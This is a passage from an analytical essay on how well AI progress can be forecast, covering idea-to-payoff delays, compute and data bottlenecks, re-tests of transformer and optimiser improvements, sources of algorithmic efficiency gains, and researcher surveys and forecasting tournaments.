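The average wait is 16 years under the main rule and about 12 under the commercial one. Counting from earlier papers changes the average by about as much. Seppo Linnainmaa described the calculation behind backpropagation in 1970 but didn't apply it to neural networks. Kunihiko Fukushima published a network with a layout much like a convolutional network's in 1980 but didn't train it by backpropagation. Counting from those papers gives waits of 42 years for backpropagation and 32 for convolutional networks, and raises the average to about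 20.

Changing the definition of payoff changes the times for individual ideas more than it changes the average. Convolutional networks took almost twice as long as LSTM to reach a breakthrough, but a third as long to reach a commercial service. What counts as a breakthrough is also open to choice, since convolutional networks had set records on small tests of handwritten digits well before 2012. A figure for how long ideas typically take therefore means little without the definition used to calculate it.

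The two newest ideas in the table have the shortest waits, which makes progress look faster than it used to be. Some of the speedup may be real, because far more people now work on machine learning. But the table can't yet include any idea from 2014 that takes more than 12 years to succeed. If one takes 26 years, it will enter the table in 2040 and raise the average wait for recent ideas.

A larger distortion is that all six ideas worked. *Timing Technology*, an essay on why people foresee technologies correctly but misjudge the date, describes how a success overshadows similar earlier attempts that failed. Suppose researchers in those years had 60 ideas that seemed about equally promising, and only these six have succeeded so far. Someone choosing among the 60 had a one-in-ten chance of picking a success. She could not have relied on the 16-year average to predict her wait, because it covers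 only successful ideas and she would not have known whether hers was one until it succeeded.

### Waiting for data

Alexander Wissner-Gross made a similar comparison in 2016, in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. For each of six well-publicised successes, he measured how long it came after the main algorithm was published and how long after the main dataset was released.

| Success | Years after the algorithm | Years after the dataset |
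|---|---|---|
| Recognising spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects almost as well as people, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

Wissner-Gross found that AI breakthroughs came, on average, about 18 years after the key algorithm was proposed but less than 3 years after the key dataset became available. He suggested that the algorithms were already in the literature before somebody collected the right data, and that building datasets deliberately could speed up breakthroughs by a factor of ten.

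This large gap is weaker evidence than it looks. GoogLeNet's success was a score on ImageNet, so it could not have come before ImageNet. The same is true of success on the Atari games. People also tend to build a large dataset when they think methods are nearly good enough to use it, in which case the approaching success helps explain the dataset. Whichever ingredient arrives last will also have the shortest wait before the success. Deep Blue ran on chess chips that IBM had built for it, so a comparison based on hardware would probably have made chips look like the bottleneck.

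The long waits between an algorithm and its success also depend partly on what counts as the same algorithm. In five of the six cases, Wissner-Gross credits a "variant" of the old algorithm. GoogLeNet was much deeper than the networks of 1989 and included design ideas that nobody had then. If those changes were necessary, the method that succeeded was quite new.

His 2016 essay suggested that people might already have the algorithms and hardware for machines to pass standardised exams within a few years, if someone trained them on the right data. Language models did pass many such exams by 2023, and he was right that large amounts of text would be essential. But the models also relied on the transformer, which appeared a year after his essay, and on far more compute than anyone had used for a model in 2016.

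### Waiting for compute

Hinton blamed the long wait for neural networks mostly on slow computers and small datasets. The pseudonymous writer gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, adds that the wait was longer than the hardware alone required. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive demonstrations years earlier on the supercomputers of the time. But they could find those techniques only by running many failed versions, and nobody would give them a supercomputer for that.

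For example, suppose that one successful training run costs $1 million, that researchers need 100 attempts to find the right settings, and that the price of compute halves every two years. A group with $1 million could get the result today if it already knew the settings, but if it had to search for them, it would have to wait about 13 years for the price to fall a hundredfold. A forecast based on when computers could run the finished method would therefore be about 13 years too early.

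The same draft describes a trap for methods that need scale. When computers are weak and data scarce, a researcher can improve a system by building in her own knowledge, for instance by programming a vision system to detect edges. A general method that learns everything from examples will perform worse, so it attracts little money and few students and continues to lag. Its poor record then becomes a reason to doubt claims that it will improve with more compute. The method escapes the trap when hardware becomes so cheap that a single graphics card is enough for it to beat the specialised methods.

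This fits the history of neural networks well, but it is little help in choosing what to fund. Many methods that do badly at small scale would also do badly at large scale, and supporters of any failing method can say that it needs a bigger computer. gwern goes further and argues that no alternative history could have brought the revival forward by much, even if someone had invented backpropagation in the 1950s. That is hard to reconcile with Hinton's view that small starting weights were also to blame, since researchers could have corrected that mistake on the computers they had.

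Sometimes nobody builds a technology even when everything it needs is available. *Timing Technology* quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the virtual reality company Oculus, as saying that somebody could have built his headset for about $500 in mid-2008, several years before he did, but nobody was paying attention. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of component prices would have predicted the headset too early.

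### The hardware lottery

The kind of compute that gets cheaper determines which methods benefit. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay of that name. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are the standard example. Running one mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, which involves many small sums that a computer can do at the same time. Ordinary processors of the 1990s did a few operations at once, while graphics cards did many because drawing a video game also takes many small sums. Game players paid for the cards' development. The transformer suited these cards better than recurrent networks did because it can process all the words of a passage together during training. A recurrent network has to finish one word before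 it starts the next, which leaves much of the card idle.

A forecaster who takes this argument seriously has to predict both the quality of an idea and the direction of a chip industry that may be serving another market. A failure doesn't necessarily show that an idea is bad, since one that lost on graphics cards might have won on different chips. The argument is difficult to test because hardly anybody will pay to build those chips. Once one idea has won, it also becomes harder for others to displace it. Rush had this in mind when he expected to lose his bet against the transformer.

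### Published gains, re-tested

For a funder, how much an idea improves results matters as much as when it succeeds. The improvement reported in the original paper is a poor guide, because researchers want their new method to do well and have usually spent longer adjusting it than the method they compare it with. It is fairer to implement many methods in one program and train them all on the same data with about the same compute.

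In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested changes proposed to the transformer in its first three years. Their standard model had 223 million parameters. They pre-trained each variant on the same web text, then measured how well it understood and summarised text and answered questions. In a separate test, they trained each variant from scratch on translation. Of the 51 variants they reported, 15 finished pre-training with a lower error than the standard transformer, and 7 of those reduced the error by less than 1%.

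The variants that clearly helped were mostly small changes, had more parameters, or ran more slowly. Several others had been developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used for the test, which suggests that some gains depend on details of the software. To check whether they had implemented the losing variants incorrectly, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new versions were correct.

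A more serious objection is that the researchers used nearly the same settings for every variant, and a new method may need its own. They replied that a really useful change should not depend on careful tuning. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat its first result, and neither matched the standard model.

The few changes that clearly survived the re-test have lasted. They include SwiGLU, a small change to the formula that a network applies to the numbers inside each layer; RMS normalisation, a simpler way of keeping those numbers in a steady range; and the mixture of experts. All three are now common in large language models. In 2021, the re-test was a much better guide to which changes would last than the published claims were. But its results and the later adoption were not fully independent. Noam Shazeer proposed SwiGLU,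 helped to develop the modern mixture of experts and was on the team that ran the re-test, and the re-test itself may have led others to adopt these changes.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and scored them on 12 benchmarks. They trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance. Of 19 modifications (their count of 20 includes the unmodified model), six beat the unmodified model by more than that variation would readily explain, seven were indistinguishable from it, and six were worse.

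When 19 changes are tested, some may appear to help by chance. After a correction for this, two improvements remained, Softpick and HybridNorm. The better one, Softpick, raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. Even that may be optimistic, because three runs give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance. Zhao and colleagues also report a more cautious comparison for Softpick, with a 0.5% chance of so large a difference if the change had no effect. Multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of tests gives about 10%, which most researchers would not accept as a discovery.

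Zhao and colleagues then trained 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm failed in all three attempts, with its numbers growing until training broke down. The modifications that finished training still helped or hurt as they had at 1.2 billion. But among those that had seemed to help, the ranking at 1.2 billion did not predict the ranking at 3 billion. The team used one recipe throughout, so some of the failed modifications might work with better settings.

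### Optimisers and the weak baseline

The clearest case of inflated gains is in optimisers, the rules that set how much each weight changes at each training step. Most developers have used one called AdamW for years. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists the speed-ups over AdamW that ten other papers claimed for their own methods. Eight claimed a twofold speed-up, meaning the same result with half the training.

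The team compared 11 optimisers, including AdamW, on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with various amounts of training text. They searched for good settings for each optimiser separately, which the transformer re-tests did not do. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank from about 1.4 times on the smallest models to 1.1 times on the largest. A 1.1-times speedup saves about 9% of the training cost, whereas a twofold speedup would save half.

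Most of the missing gain had come from comparing new methods with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many papers ran AdamW with the settings OpenAI published for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues made it up to twice as fast on a small model by changing only the learning rate, so tuning AdamW could match the main speedup reported for a new method.

Even careful re-tests disagree. A study by Semenov and colleagues, published at about the same time, ranked the optimiser Muon below some rivals that it had beaten in the test by Wen and colleagues. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to hardware. They used 128 of Google's chips, which work efficiently only with large batches, meaning that the model processes a lot of text between changes to its weights. Semenov and colleagues apparently used between one and eight graphics cards, which suit smaller batches, and small batches favour methods that average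 out noise. The hardware lottery may therefore have operated on a small scale here, with two competent teams picking different winners because they had different machines.

Developers will adopt a method even if its measured gain is modest. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its very large model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon. A 9% saving is worthwhile on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, provided that it persists in models far larger than those in the re-test.

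### How the total gain divides up

If most single changes do so little, it is puzzling that language models now need so much less compute to reach a given level of performance. An earlier analysis of published models by Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out which ideas produced this reduction.

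Researchers replaced parts of a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The better activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, the modern way of marking word order by 1.44, and moving one normalisation step by 1.87. Changes to the schedule that slows learning towards the end of training made less than 5% difference. As with the optimisers, papers that proposed an improvement gave higher estimates than later comparisons by other people.

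Multiplying these numbers together can also overstate their combined effect. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes would suggest that a modern transformer needs 3.43 times less compute than one built like the 2017 original. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four together, the difference was only 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than a complete Model T because the parts don't fit each other. Someone who predicts next year's models by multiplying this year's claimed improvements will overshoot for the same reason, even if every claim is accurate.

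All the changes that could be tested, including the move from LSTM to the transformer, gave a combined factor of six to eight in these small models. Including other people's estimates for better data, better tokenization, and mixtures of experts raised it to about 76, far below 22,000.

The explanation they propose is that some gains grow with the amount of compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve of the form

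error above the minimum = *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is compute, *A* is a constant and α measures how fast the error falls. They estimated α at 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The difference looks tiny, but it compounds. From these two values, the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to *C* to the power 0.28 (that is, 1 − 0.067/0.093), so each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it. Six such increases multiply it by almost 50.

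Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level of the long-run trend for notable models in 2023, although the largest training runs that year used far more. The table shows the resulting shares, which are fractions of the logarithm of the total gain because the individual gains multiply.

| Change | Factor saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
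| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360 | 100% |

The second row refers to a 2022 correction, when DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 6,930, but its detailed calculation gives 3,360.) For training with only 10¹⁶ operations, about a millionth of the 2023 scale, the total gain could be as small as 20, which is less than computer hardware improved over a decade. A university group and a large company could therefore correctly report very different payoffs from the same ideas.

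The table's reliability depends on extrapolation from experiments in which the largest model had about 29 million adjustable numbers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that an earlier version of the analysis extended its results across five orders of magnitude, and that the relationship between gains and scale could change over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two values of α by a quarter in either direction, keeping the curves fixed to their measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the 2022 correction still made up most of the total each time, so the finding that a few changes dominate is more reliable than the size of the total.

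Epoch AI also suspects that better training data, which the experiments left out, explains much of the improvement. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a direct test from September 2026. Researchers chose one published model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

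This conflicts with the earlier table less than it appears to, because the experiment starts in 2019, when the transformer had already replaced the LSTM. Both studies imply that later changes to the transformer have saved little compute. They disagree about data. The 2025 study, which relied on published comparisons, put most historical web collections within a factor of three of one another. The newer experiment scored models mainly on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and recent collections are filtered to select text likely to raise such scores. The Pile, a broad collection full of patents, code and medical papers, did worse than the much smaller collection from 2019. The order might well be different on a test of programming.

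Measuring ideas by how much compute they save also undervalues some of them. Dwarkesh Podcast notes that many changes to model design exist to stop very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory. Such a change will show almost no benefit in a small experiment, although nobody could train the largest models without it.

### What a small experiment could have revealed

The transformer set records in translation as soon as it appeared, and it beat the LSTM even in small models, whereas some methods look worse until they are scaled up. A forecaster in 2017 could see that it worked, but couldn't tell from one comparison that its lead would keep growing.

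She might have found that out with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2017. The growing lead did not depend on later refinements either, since a transformer with the older parts had an α of 0.089, close to the modern one's. But with hindsight, Gundlach and colleagues knew which two designs to compare and could draw on years of other people's work on how to choose the settings.

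Even with that knowledge, the forecast would have been wide. Removing the other changes from the range of 485 to 35,860 leaves a factor of about 50 to 3,700 for the transformer alone. A funder in 2018 could have used that range to decide to move money away from LSTMs, but not to estimate how much compute the move would eventually save.

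## Researcher surveys and forecasting tournaments

Surveys and forecasting tournaments record the ordinary forecasts that people would otherwise forget. Survey organisers ask many researchers the same questions once and pool the answers, with no penalty for careless guesses. Tournament organisers score each forecaster's answers against what happens, and often let forecasters revise them as news comes in or after debating one another.

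### Thirty-two milestones

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported a survey that Grace has since repeated three times with nearly the same questions. In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 answered. They asked when AI would be able to reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school history essay. Each respondent saw only some of the milestones, so the forecast for a milestone may rest on as few as 24 people's answers.

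Some respondents named the years by which they thought AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone. Others estimated the chance that AI would reach it within 10 years and within two longer periods. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers to get a probability for every year, then averaged the curves. Their forecast for a milestone is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

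In June 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the panel's median dates with what had happened. He counted six milestones that came earlier than predicted and six that came later or were overdue, and called the accuracy "mind-boggling". The panel had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, but it still could not.

Alexander's table lists six milestones as early and eight as late, rather than six of each. Of the eight, three arrived up to a year after the predicted date and five were overdue and still unmet. Ignoring misses of a year or less would leave five late milestones. Alexander described the grading as hard and subjective, and he relied at least partly on three judges. Two of the six early milestones were reconstructing a scene from a video and transcribing speech in many accents. He marked both as reached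 when scoring the 2016 survey but as unreached when scoring a later one. Without them, only four milestones were early.

The tally also depends on when Alexander checked, which was June 2023. All six milestones that had happened early were predicted for 2026. Nine others predicted for 2026 had not happened yet, but he could not count them as late. They come due this year, so a fair tally of the 2016 survey is only now becoming possible.

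The panel's record of only one miss outside its range is also less impressive than it sounds. Alexander calls the range a 90% interval, but it runs from the 10% date to the 90% date and so contains only 80% of the probability. About one milestone in five should eventually fall outside it. In 2023, 15 of the 32 milestones had neither happened nor reached their 50% date, so they could not have missed yet.

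The panel's most striking success depends on how one summarises the answers. Alexander's median shows the researchers expecting AI to write a good school history essay in 2023, the year he judged that it did. The averaged curves of Grace and colleagues put the date at 2026, three years too late.

The largest errors emerged only after Alexander's check. The 2016 panel's median date for AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. If that counts, the panel's date was about 26 years too late.

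### The same list six years later

Grace's research project repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes it as a rerun that put almost identical questions to authors from the same two conferences. This lets us compare two forecasts of the same events. The table shows the nine milestones that Alexander counted as reached when he scored the 2022 survey.

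| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Reached, in Alexander's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
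| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

Forecasts for these nine milestones were too late by a net average of 1.6 years in the 2016 survey and 5.7 years in the 2022 survey, even though the 2022 respondents had six more years of evidence. Alexander estimates that the 2022 respondents gave eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance each of happening as early as they did.

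The 2022 panel even gave future dates for three milestones that AI had already reached, including the poker milestone, which a program called Pluribus reached in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the questions as harder than they were. That doesn't explain the panel's forecasts for the five milestones that, according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT was the first to reach. The panel expected them to take between four and ten years, but OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after the survey closed.

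Alexander's explanation is that respondents convert a feeling of difficulty into a number of years from now. If they always take "hard but feasible" to mean "in about six years", their forecast in 2016 will be right for a task achieved in 2022, but the same forecast in 2022 will be wrong for a task achieved in 2023. The medians fit this account fairly well. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years ahead. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years ahead and another six were exactly ten years ahead. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, about half of the six years it would have moved if respondents always gave the same number of years.

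The order in which advances arrive may matter more to a funder than the dates, since a panel whose forecasts are all five years too late can still show which project will finish first. The 2022 panel also predicted the order poorly. Alexander put the correlation between predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match.

### Every task and every job

The main question in these surveys is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a point called "high-level machine intelligence". A second question is when machines could do every job better and more cheaply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers the 2022 survey and a larger one from October 2023, which drew on six publication venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth survey,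 which dates from December 2024 but appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the fourth survey's main figures.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
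| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, so their result is not directly comparable with the others in the series.

Nobody can score these dates yet, but they appear inconsistent. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. In all four surveys, it is more than half a century later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before answering the jobs question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought machines would take over last, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. Also, only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue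 without a major disruption.

The answer format also affects forecasts. In 2023, respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away on the combined curve, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. When the organisers instead had respondents estimate how far their own area had come towards human level during their careers, the median projection was 19 years.

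The combined date for machines to do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, but changing the answer format within the 2023 survey moved it by 17 years. Respondents' backgrounds mattered even more in 2016. People who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America, while seniority and citations had no clear effect.

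All three revisions since 2016 have moved the tasks date earlier, by one, 13 and five years. Forecasters who use everything they know should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. Three revisions are too few to prove a pattern, and the largest followed surprises. But they fit the milestone evidence that researchers expected progress later than it came.

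A biased sample might also explain some of the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the organisers paid respondents, kept the topic in the invitation vague and compared those who answered with those who did not. In 2023, people with first degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, so the pooled date may be slightly late. According to Portfolio, staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the newest survey because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the organisers find names. These staff may know the most about what is about to work. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

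### Experts and laypeople

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. This was the best-known evidence on whether expertise helps until AI Impacts rechecked the data, and people cited it as a reason to ignore AI researchers' forecasts.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the finding to a misread column in a spreadsheet. The column was one of eight that recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction, and it marked predictions that rested on expert authority without further argument, not predictions made by experts. An AI researcher who justified a date with a model of computer progress was therefore counted as a "non-expert", while a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could be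 counted as an "expert". Rodney Brooks and four other well-known forecasters appeared in both groups. The column marked 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts Armstrong and Sotala said they had compared. Both agreed that there had been an error.

Armstrong then split the same data into four groups by occupation. Of the predictions by people working on artificial general intelligence, 54% placed it 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The data are thin, and the difference may have more to do with who joins the field than with what its members learn there, since people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. The correction also doesn't measure the accuracy of the predictions, since nearly all the predicted events are still in the future.

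### Contests on benchmark scores

Tournaments can test forecasters' accuracy directly because their questions resolve within a few years. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, sponsored a contest, with cash prizes, to forecast the best scores AI would reach on several benchmarks. He reviewed the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, the best model scored about 7% when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to the forecast for three years later. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was somewhat slower than they expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

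A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began the same summer. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear or biological risks. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether those who forecast the near future well held particular views about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

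| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists' figures average 24.6% and the superforecasters' 9.7%. If the benchmark figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the one reached, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many such questions. But there are only four questions here, and the same improvements in language models' mathematics and reading are behind all four results, so they may be closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

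The same forecasters were much too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their other errors. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least 32 times the actual amount. Adjusting these forecasts on the assumption that experts always expect technology too late would have made them worse.

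Across all the resolved questions, specialists forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The typical individual did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. On the AI benchmarks, however, predicting no change would have been even less accurate than the forecasters were. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat extending the trend.

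The organisers found almost no relation between accuracy on these short-term questions and views about catastrophes by 2100. A good record of predicting next year's test scores therefore gives little reason to prefer someone's date for a distant event. The next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

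### A forecast for 2030, reached early

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every month. Its members include AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. In late 2025 they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on problems from one calendar quarter after the survey closed.

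That quarter's set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment beneath the article. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 then solved five, two more than those models combined.

Lucky scores are also more likely on small problem sets. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get at least five out of 15 about one time in 20. The question concerns the best score by any model, so one lucky run among many can determine the result. The median forecast will still be wrong, because the institute has confirmed that the question will resolve at 33% or higher. But some of the error may have come from overlooking how the benchmark works, rather than from misjudging how fast AI is improving. The panel's forecasts also varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected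 at least 60% by 2030.

LEAP shows that question wording can mislead even the people who wrote the question. Some of its questions have no objective answer, such as whether AI progress by 2030 will have been "rapid", so the institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate would also answer 23% if she expected 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid". The institute changed the wording after a critic objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

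### Why dates for general AI can move later

Metaculus has two long-running questions on general AI. The easier one requires a system that can do well on a university admissions test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The tasks in the harder one include answering expert questions in any subject, handling programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. Both also require the system to pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a person.

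The forecasts have swung widely. Alexander writes that the median for the easier question started at 2055 and dropped to 2033 after OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years for no reason he could identify. In April 2022 it fell sharply again, after Google showed that a larger language model improved as expected. Some forecasters defended that revision, arguing that a predictable result still removes doubt. One of the site's best forecasters said that the earlier estimate had been badly out of line with the field.

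More recently, the dates have moved a little later. The median for the harder question was 2031 in December 2024, according to Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), and October 2032 in July 2026, according to Metaculus's list of questions. Over much the same period, AI systems earned gold-level scores at the Olympiad and surpassed the LEAP panel's forecast for 2030. It seems odd that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks yet pushed back the date for general AI.

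One reason is that a question with several requirements resolves only when a system has met all of them. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to manage the expert questions in 2028, the programming in 2029 and the Lego in 2032, so her date for the whole question is 2032. If the expert questions and the programming each come two years early but robots' hands improve more slowly than she expected, she might move the Lego to 2034. Her overall date would then also move to 2034, even though she had underestimated progress on the other two benchmarks.

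The passage of time also moves dates later. A forecaster might think that if general AI has not yet arrived, it has a 10% chance of arriving in the next year. Her median wait is then always about six and a half years, so her median date would have moved from mid-2031 in December 2024 to early 2033 in July 2026 without her changing her mind. The actual Metaculus median moved slightly less, so on this model forecasters became a little more optimistic over those 19 months even though their date moved later. But waiting alone would have moved the date less for a forecaster who was confident of a particular year, and the people answering the question also changed.

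Metaculus has some skill at forecasting AI. Vasco Grilo, one of its users, compared its forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula that extrapolates from how often similar events have happened. Alexander reports that the site's forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. The margin may be smaller for AI because AI is harder to forecast, or because the site picked harder questions about it. Most of those questions close within months or a few years, so the result is only weak evidence that the site can forecast a date in the 2030s.

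### Few questions about methods

Nearly all of these forecasts are about capabilities, so a panel could get them all right without any idea which research direction would produce the results.

Some of the 2016 milestones come closer to testing a research direction, because they limit how much a system may learn from. One is a program that beats the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played, about 50,000. Another is a system that recognises an object in real scenes after seeing a single labelled picture of it, and a third is one that beats novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of training. The 2016 panel's median dates were mid-2024 for Go, 2024 for object recognition and 2021 for Atari. Its date for the school essay was 2023, so learning from few examples and writing essays looked about equally near.

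Alexander counted none of the three data-limited milestones as reached in 2023, but he counted the essay as done, thanks to language models trained on far more text than any person could read. The 2022 panel had postponed its forecasts for those three milestones to 2032, 2027 and 2027. A funder who used the 2016 dates to choose between research on learning from few examples and research on learning from enormous amounts of text would have had no warning that the second was about to advance faster.

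Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, describes an online poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. About 52% thought that artificial general intelligence needs a fundamental discovery, 19% that current methods are enough, and 26% that they might be. The question set no deadline and named no method, so nobody can score the answers. The sample also may not represent the field. In the same poll, 22% said that artificial general intelligence, defined as doing a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a well-trained person, already exists.

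Metaculus's questions about transformers are much easier to score, but few people answer them. About 1,900 forecasters had contributed to the question on the first general AI system by July 2026, while the latest figure for one of the transformer questions came from 19.

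## Tests of predicting which research idea will work

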